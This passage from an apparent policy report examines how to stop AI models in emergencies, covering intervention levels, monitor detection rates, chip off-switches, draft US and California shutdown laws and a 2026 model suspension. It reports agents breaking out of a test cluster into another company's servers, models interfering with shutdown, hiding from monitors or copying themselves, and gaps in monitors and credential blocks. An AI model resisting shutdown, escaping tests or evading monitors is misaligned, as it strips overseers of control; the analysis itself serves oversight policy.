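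The government also has to improve how it handles incident reports. Services Australia took four days to investigate OpenAI's email and report the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. New York will give developers less time than that to report an incident. It will also require each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact. Australia could do the same and give developers an emergency contact of its own, so that the next warning does not go to a general inbox.

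## Building the technical means to stop a model

An incident report helps in an emergency only if somebody can act on it. Stopping a model may mean closing one customer's account, cancelling an agent's passwords or cutting power to a building full of chips. Feldgoise and colleagues call these "intervention levels", and whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner". The owner can act narrowly or broadly at each level, and broader actions usually disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident.

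### Where someone can intervene

The table applies that scheme to seven levels.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can act | What a broad action also interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Suspend one account | Suspend everyone with a similar pattern of use | Developer, or a cloud provider that resells the model | Innocent customers' work |
| Agent's credentials | Cancel one password or access key | Cancel every key the agent holds | Owners of the systems the agent uses | Other software using the same keys |
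| Hosted model | Refuse one type of request | Withdraw the model | Developer or hosting provider | Every product built on the model |
| Training run | Pause and save progress | End the run | Developer | Research that depends on the run |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect a whole cluster | Data-centre operator or internet provider | Other traffic on the same connection |
| Chip cluster | Disconnect one chip | Stop every job on the cluster | Data-centre operator or cloud provider | Other customers' jobs |
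| Data centre | Cut power to one hall | Cut power to the site, including its backup supply | Site operator; the electricity company controls only the grid supply | Everything in the building |

A developer can stop its own hosted model without visiting each data centre, because it can refuse requests before they reach the chips. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass says that an emergency shutdown is possible for a centralised system under its operator's full control, but much harder once an AI program has permission to act on other machines. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reported that most experts consider a single switch for AI impractical, partly because AI systems run in many data centres with backup equipment.

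Agents are harder to stop partly because they have a "harness" as well as a model. The harness is the software that sends requests to the model and gives it memory and tools. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. Withdrawing the model may therefore interrupt the agent only briefly.

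Cancelling an agent's credentials works whichever model the agent uses. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Such a product can block only the credentials its operator knows about, so an agent that has stolen a password or created an account elsewhere may keep that access.

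Pausing a training run is fairly cheap, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one. If the chips in the 100-day run described earlier stood idle for a day, the developer would lose about $1.7 million, or 1% of the run's cost.

Opinions differ on how easy it is to cut a data centre's power. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting the grid supply "at best a weak backstop" and cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Both views can be right, because a cooperative operator can switch off the generators as well as the grid supply, but officials who have only the electricity company's help can cut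 only the grid supply.

### Measures short of a full stop

The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, shows what a law could require. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' print, a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

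- **Throttling** slows the model's answers or limits its users or computing power. This can delay an attack that needs thousands of requests, but not one that needs a single dangerous answer.
- **Restricting a capability** removes one function, such as running code, while customers continue to use the rest.
- **Suspending the model** stops it while engineers investigate.
- **Falling back** moves dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The developer must keep that version ready to run, and must check that it doesn't have the same fault.
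- **Shutting the model down** ends its operation.

The department would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill leaves the choice of graduated measures to the department. The bill's list of required capabilities also does not mention pausing a training run or cancelling an agent's credentials, though officials might read "shut down such technology" to include them. Naming both would be better, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal test and not through a customer's account.

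A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators need both to find out why the incident happened. But cutting the power first could erase the chips' working memory, including an agent's unfinished instructions. If there is time, engineers should disconnect the machines from the network and copy their memory and logs before turning them off.

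Under the bill, the department would have to issue its binding rule within 90 days of enactment, but it would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build a shutdown capability before the department published those standards.

### Who or what should react first

Some incidents develop too quickly for a committee to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents such as several AI systems setting each other off faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings go out of range. For a system that is actively trying to evade control, the paper recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, which people authorise one by one and keep in place until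 they have verified that the threat is gone.

Staff may not know at first which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's new procedure avoids that problem by making a pause the default. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The default pause matters more than the alarm, because OpenAI's staff had warnings in June and July and let the tests continue or resumed them. However, an agent that takes one action per second could still take 1,800 actions in those 30 minutes.

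Neither a person nor a circuit breaker can react to something the monitor misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each in ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. That leaves 12 attacks that it caught in between one and nine trials. Its average detection rate must therefore lie between

(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23% and (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%

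The attacks were meant to be difficult, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour may be higher. Still, the measured rate is too low for a company to rely on this kind of monitor alone to trigger a shutdown.

Gruetzemacher also argues that a circuit breaker should "fail safe", disconnecting the AI if the mechanism breaks or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for an experimental agent. But if a model helps to run a hospital, a faulty switch could cause an emergency, so the safe default may be to fall back to a simpler system.

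### Case one: criminals using hosted accounts

Suppose a gang uses 40 accounts on a company's hosted model to write malicious software. The least disruptive measure that would work is for the developer, or the cloud provider that resells the model, to suspend those accounts. If the gang opens new accounts, the developer can block the internet addresses or harness it uses, or temporarily restrict the model's hacking skills. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention disconnecting chips, but that would be a poor choice here because the same chips serve many other customers.

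Suspending 40 known accounts affects few innocent users, but blocking a pattern of use can affect many more. If the model has ten million users and the developer's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, 10,000 innocent people will lose access. Many may be security researchers, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

To check that the suspensions worked, the developer should confirm that the suspended accounts no longer get answers and search its logs for similar requests from new accounts. It should also ask the gang's victims whether the attacks have stopped, because the gang may have moved to another company's model, which the developer's logs would not show. If it has moved, the developer should give other developers and the police the details they need to recognise the gang.

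### Case two: an agent leaving its test environment

If an agent on a developer's test cluster breaks into another company's server, as happened to Hugging Face, the developer should cut the cluster's outside connections, cancel the agent's credentials and pause its processes. The developer can leave its public models running unless they took part or show the same behaviour. If the developer rents the cluster, the cloud provider may have to help. The other company must close any accounts or connections that the agent opened on its system, because the developer has no control over them.

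The main side effect of disconnecting a cluster is that it interrupts other experiments running there. The developer can reduce this disruption by running risky tests on a separate cluster, which it can disconnect without stopping other work.

To confirm that the agent has stopped, the developer should not rely on the agent itself or on any system it could have altered. Separate equipment that records all traffic leaving the cluster, and the other company's logs, would provide better evidence. In tests, some models have interfered with instructions to shut them down. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its human controllers. That would defeat a switch that depended on those passwords, but a technician could still unplug the network cable.

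Restarting too soon can undo all of this. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, agents were back on the internet by the next day. To prevent this, Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the immediate damage, from neutralisation, which removes the cause. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for checks before restoring normal operation. In this case, engineers would have to find any programs, keys or messages the agent had left behind before reconnecting the cluster.

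### Case three: open weights on servers in several countries

In the third case, criminals download an open-weights model, remove its safeguards and run it on 200 rented servers in several countries. The original developer can take down the download page, which may slow the spread of new copies, but it cannot recall existing ones. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about 27 minutes.

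The least disruptive measure that would work is for the hosting companies to disconnect those 200 servers and preserve their contents for investigators. The police may have to ask each company separately under its own country's law. Meanwhile, likely victims can block the attacking addresses and fix the weaknesses the criminals are using. Lawful users of the same model can carry on as before, but other customers who share a server with the criminals may lose service.

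Complete success is unlikely. If each server has an independent 95% chance of going offline within a day, about ten will still be running, and the chance of stopping all 200 is:

0.95^200 ≈ 0.0035%, or about 1 in 28,500

A single surviving copy of a model is enough to start it again. In NDTV, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot describes an even harder case, in which AI helps spread a self-copying computer worm. Responders would then have to stop the copies on every infected device at the same time.

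Officials can confirm only that a particular attack has stopped, by checking that the hosting companies disconnected the known servers and that victims no longer see attacks from those servers. They cannot rule out other copies of the model, because nobody has a complete list of who downloaded the weights.

Published weights therefore limit what any shutdown law can achieve. Such a law is still useful because many frontier models remain on their developers' machines. Running a large model for many users also takes a lot of hardware, which gives hosting companies a chance to notice and disconnect the biggest operations. But the limits of shutdown strengthen the case for testing an open model's dangerous capabilities before publication, while someone can still decide not to release it.

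### Switches inside the chips

Some researchers want to control the chips themselves, so that a state could stop a copy without knowing where it was. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. It proposes that chips should instead stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue:

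1. Each chip contains thousands of small security circuits.
2. A circuit generates a number that it will use only once and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to produce a licence for the chip.
4. A circuit that has not recently received a valid licence disables essential parts of the chip.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limits on the connections between chips. These could make it impractical to combine thousands of chips for one training run while still allowing smaller jobs.

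Neither measure would work on chips already in use that lack the necessary hardware. Axios notes that versions of chip licensing exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism in every such chip.

The switch would itself attract attackers. When researchers discussed the idea in 2024, HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that it could give hackers "a juicy target". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, points to an earlier example, the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, whose built-in back door for officials came with severe security weaknesses.

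This objection applies less to the controls that developers already have. A hacker who steals an administrator's password can already shut down a hosted model, and a company can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve the most drastic actions. The AI Kill Switch Act would also leave the controls with each company, so it would not create one master switch to steal. Someone might send a false shutdown order, but the company could check by calling a known official.

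Chip licences carry a greater risk because one authority's key could affect an enormous number of chips. If licences last one day, a fault at the authority could stop all those chips within a day, but if they last 30 days, a dangerous model could keep running for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it.

### Could a state stop an AI everywhere?

If an AI had spread to machines around the world, a government might consider shutting down the infrastructure those machines all use. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might try this quickly and alone, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

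One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, but the pulses might badly damage power grids. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

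Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but still very difficult. Officials could target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all the root servers stopped, most address lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. A capable AI could still connect to other computers by using their numerical addresses directly.

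Officials could instead disconnect the physical network. Disabling important undersea cables and the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links. Nguyen told USA Today that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that an agent's harness stopped. According to Vermeer's analysis, even that might not work, because the AI could survive on disconnected machines.

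The third option is to release specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. These tools are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer's study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, so it does not show that shutdown is generally impossible. He suggests that where officials know which machines are involved, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. The practical lesson is to prepare for the stage when an AI is still on identifiable machines.

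### Keeping dependent services running

Even a well-aimed shutdown can harm people who rely on the model. Papernot told NDTV that cutting off computing power will become harder to justify as businesses and public institutions automate more of their work. Companies can prepare for a shutdown by listing the processes that use AI and arranging alternatives for the most important ones. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies face a greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

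A second supplier may not be enough if everyone switches at once. Suppose one model handles 40% of all AI requests, and its competitors handle the other 60% while using 80% of their capacity. If that model were shut down, its competitors could handle only 75% of all requests at full capacity, and a quarter would go unanswered. Hospitals and emergency services should reserve capacity in advance or keep a way to work without AI.

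### What a credible drill would show

A documented shutdown procedure may fail in an emergency because a password has expired or nobody is sure who is allowed to use it. California's expert panel recommended requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down, according to CalMatters. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, calls for regular exercises and clear rules on when to escalate. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

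Discussion exercises can test such decisions, but they cannot show whether a developer's controls work. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that working out who was behind the attack was essential to shaping the international response.

For that, the company has to stop a real system. A credible drill would include these features:

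- **Surprise.** The staff on duty do not know the date, and some drills take place at night or during heavy use.
- **A real agent.** A harmless test agent tries to use several accounts and machines, and staff have to find all of them.
- **A failed control.** The organisers disable the usual method, so that staff have to use another one.
- **Outside measurement.** Independent observers record the time from the first alarm to the agent's last action, using equipment the agent cannot reach.
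- **Recovery.** Dependent services move to their backups, and engineers complete their safety checks before restarting the model.

One successful shutdown drill is weak evidence that the next shutdown will work. Even if a company succeeds in all ten of ten independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. No company could shut down its main product that many times for practice, but companies could test account suspensions and credential blocks every week and limit full shutdowns to a few drills each year.

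## Who may order a shutdown in the United States

As of early December 2026, no American law gave an official a dedicated power to shut down an AI model that its company wanted to keep running. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The proposed AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision mainly to the company, and a California proposal would let state officials step in when a company refuses to act.

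### The clause Newsom vetoed in 2024

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in August 2024. Under SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not published weights on other people's machines. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would use this ability. No official would have had a specific power to order a shutdown, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law.

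Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the companies that called the bill a threat to innovation and criticised its "technically infeasible requirements".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Jackson noted that an expert report published in June 2025 did not mention a kill switch. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, has no shutdown requirement either.

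Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. He signed an executive order on AI oversight on 18 September (Ruskin, *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*, 2026) and announced the advisers five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). One idea then under consideration was to make companies develop an emergency shutoff (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). The November proposal added a state power to order a shutdown, going further than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

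### How a federal order would work

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has the most detailed procedure of the three proposals. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' print of the bill, an order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement.
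2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, tells users and operators how the order may affect them, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. Officials verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
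5. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report.
6. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. It must keep obeying in the meantime.
7. The Secretary has five days from that petition to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition fails.
8. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

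A company that petitions the Secretary at the last moment may therefore wait a week for an answer. But the bill does not require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so it could ask the D.C. Circuit on the first day to suspend the order while the court hears the case. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

A covered incident is any of the four events that a company would have to report: at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario". Only the first requires actual harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* therefore describes the power too narrowly, as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm".

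The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad, covering any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The print's examples are serious and include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights. But the general wording could also fit a customer-service agent that learns to close complaints without solving them. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown in such a case, but the Secretary would still have the power to intervene.

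The bill would do less than some supporters claim. 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* describes mandatory testing before deployment, but the printed bill does not require it. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Would the fines make a company obey?

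A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported. That is a modest sum for the largest developers. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July:

$65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $178 million a day

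$20 million ÷ $178 million ≈ 11%

If an order stopped all of a company's sales, obeying it could cost about nine times as much as paying the fine. Most orders would cost less, because they might affect only one model or group of accounts, and subscribers do not all cancel on the first day. But for a company that barely meets the bill's $500 million revenue test, the maximum fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat the two companies more evenly.

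The fine also comes too late to stop an emergency, since the Secretary can impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary can act faster by referring the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court to enforce the order. A company that ignored the court would be in contempt, which would threaten its executives much more than a fine of 11% of a day's revenue.

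### Gaps in the federal text

The Secretary can act only after an incident has "occurred". A model hiding its actions from a monitor counts as an incident, so the Secretary can act in that case even if the model has harmed nobody. The requirement limits the Secretary most when people misuse a model that is working normally.

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested four AI platforms. They got past the safeguards of each and obtained usable information for an attack in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. If officials learned that a real group was using a model this way to plan an attack on the electricity grid, the plot might not count as a covered incident until the attack had caused $100 million in damage or killed ten people.

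The print mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only in the part on what companies must be able to do. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement that the bill empowered the government to act on a credible risk, and he seems to have had that wording in mind. Lawmakers could make his statement accurate by letting the Secretary act when a covered incident "is about to occur", a phrase the print already uses for lawsuits over violations.

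Lieu's office also presented the bill as a response to two events that summer, the Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which officials had restricted under export-control law. The bill's text does not clearly cover either event. In Anthropic's case, Roll Call reported that the government had learned that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. A weakness that researchers discover does not obviously fit any of the four kinds of incident.

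It is unclear whether the Secretary could have ordered a response in the Hugging Face case, because the exclusion for structured testing, which might have excused OpenAI from reporting the intrusion, would also limit the Secretary's power to act. Another reason to end the exclusion once a model leaves the test is that officials should not have to decide whether the test is over while agents are inside someone else's servers.

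An order also has no expiry date. If a company finds and repairs the fault after three months, its 48 hours to petition the Secretary and its 60 days to go to court will have passed, and the text gives it no other way to ask for a restart. A sensible Secretary would lift the order, but a hostile one could leave it in place indefinitely.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly make a shutdown order lapse unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. It could also set conditions for restarting, for instance that the company has identified the cause and an outside evaluator has checked the repair.

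### Leaving the button with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants developers that sell advanced AI models in the United States to install a kill switch and to decide for themselves when to use it. On 16 September he tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate never held a roll-call vote. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean introduced the House bill of the same name.

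Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A threshold like the one in the Kill Switch Act would remove most of that objection, since few medical products cost $100 million in computing power to develop. Paul also proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action, and he defended his bill as imperfect but necessary.

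An advantage of Kennedy's approach is that no politician could use the switch against a company. The developer also knows its own systems best and can act within minutes, but it has a strong financial reason to wait. OpenAI could have stopped its hacking tests in June and July without anyone's permission, but it let them continue or restarted them even though staff had several warnings. A duty to install a switch would not have changed that decision.

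### California's proposal

The California proposal comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with its emergency office and the four outside experts. According to UA.News, state officials could order a model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Jefferson Public Radio adds that the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

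These triggers would let the state act before anyone was hurt. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer would have to obey at once but could ask a court for a temporary injunction. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance. The proposal handles the expiry of orders and threats that have not yet caused harm better than the federal bill does. But it is only a recommendation, and drafting a statute may expose problems that a summary does not.

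A company might respond slowly or unclearly without openly refusing, for example by promising to investigate by Friday. The statute would need a deadline, perhaps a few hours, after which officials could treat inaction as a refusal.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy described it | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | State officials, if the company will not act |
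| When | A covered incident has occurred | The company judges that a model is out of control | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control |
| Limit on the measure | Proportionate to the incident | The company's choice | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| How a company can object | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | No government order to contest | Court review; temporary injunction |
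| How it ends | Not specified | The company's choice | State lifts the order when the imminent danger has passed |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill in House committee | Senate bill blocked from the fast track; House bill introduced | Recommendation |

### Who should decide?

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The print of the Kill Switch Act names the Secretary, so the criticism is too harsh about who would use the switch. It is fair about when, because the bill defines loss of control so broadly.

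The case for a federal agency is that it can see intelligence reports and issue one order for the whole country. However, Homeland Security would depend on CISA, which has lost staff and money. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will examine how much these losses have weakened CISA's ability to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks. Despite them, CISA would have to write the bill's main rules within 90 days and then judge emergencies that the developers themselves might not understand.

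Newsom argues that states should act because Washington has failed to. He accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). Some of the largest developers are also based in California, so the state could easily serve an order on them. But stopping a hosted model would cut off customers in every other state and abroad, who have no vote in California. State officials also may not see the classified intelligence that would justify an order or weigh against it.

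A court is more independent than a minister or a governor, and judges already decide urgent requests. But they cannot easily notice an emergency, because somebody has to bring them a case. In the same week that Newsom released the recommendations, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit may lead to damages and a useful precedent, but it came months after the attacks.

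The best arrangement would probably give the company a short time to act, then let an official order a limited measure at once, and require a judge to confirm the order within a few days for it to continue. Both the federal bill and the California proposal leave it to the company to start the court case. Making the government justify its order would protect a small developer that couldn't afford to fight one, and would cause little delay because the order would already be in force.

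### Political abuse, false alarms and delay

A president who disliked a company could press the Secretary to find that an incident had occurred there. The president can also dismiss the officials whom the Secretary must consult, so consulting them offers little protection. Federal testers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the government's AI testing centre had been reporting informally to a White House office. A similar risk exists in California, where a governor with national ambitions might gain from a dramatic order against an unpopular company.

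The federal bill limits the shutdown power through a list of triggers, a report to Congress and review by the D.C. Circuit. But outsiders would struggle to check the facts behind an order, because the bill exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws. A requirement to publish at least a short statement of reasons would help.

Officials could also abuse the power by not using it. The Secretary "may" order a response, and nothing in the bill lets Congress, a state or a victim require one. If a company close to the White House lost control of a model, the administration could call the episode a test. This is a good argument for letting a state act too, despite the risk of conflicting orders.

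False alarms could be common even if officials are honest and fairly accurate. Suppose that CISA examines 200 reports a year, two of which are real emergencies, and that its staff recognise 90% of emergencies but mistake 5% of the other reports for one:

0.90 × 2 = 1.8 justified orders

0.05 × 198 = 9.9 mistaken orders

About 85% of the orders would then be mistakes. At Anthropic's reported revenue, a mistaken order that stopped all sales could cost the company about $1.2 billion in the week before the Secretary had to answer its petition, and the bill provides no compensation. The best reply is that an order need not be a full shutdown. More mistakes would be tolerable if officials began by suspending a few accounts or slowing a model down.

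Delaying a shutdown out of caution is also risky, because a model might use the extra time to resist. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable a switch. Under the Kill Switch Act, several kinds of resistance are grounds for an order, but the Secretary must consult two other officials before acting, even in an emergency. Congress could let the Secretary impose a temporary measure first and consult the officials within a day.

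### Prospects in Washington and Sacramento

Trump opposes new restrictions on AI developers. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. He was speaking about guardrails in general, not a particular shutdown bill. When the White House presented its voluntary Accord later that month, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

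*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the day of Paul's objection that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had almost gone. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators did not expect progress on Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley or a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Lieu had hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act in 2026, but it was still in committee in late November, only weeks before it was due to lapse.

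A new version would have a better chance. MeriTalk reported that Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks, and that she wants legislation quickly. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted for a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. That is a lot, though Kennedy and Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, are both Republicans.

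Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll, included in Lieu's announcement, in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is better evidence for Kennedy's basic requirement than for the federal order, because a voter who wants companies to be able to stop their models may not want Homeland Security to decide when.

In California, legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December. Governor Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Jefferson Public Radio. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

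Congress could still override a California law. In June, two House members released a draft bill that would have blocked state limits on AI development for three years (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). If Congress passed a bill with similar wording, a developer ordered to stop a training run could argue that the order limited development. California would have a stronger case if it ordered the developer to suspend a finished model that was already attacking someone.

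## The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, although no statute gave it the power to shut models down. It used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. The controls lasted 18 days.

### From launch to restoration

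Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Its main instruction required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times, quotes the instruction. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the requirement,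 which applied "until further notice".

Anthropic called the letter a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, though in form it was a licence requirement. The letter did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic complied by disabling both for everyone worldwide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

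Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Fortune also described calls that week between Dario Amodei and senior officials about the weakness. If those calls came before the letter, Anthropic already knew of the concern when the letter arrived, although a disputed phone call does not amount to formal notice.

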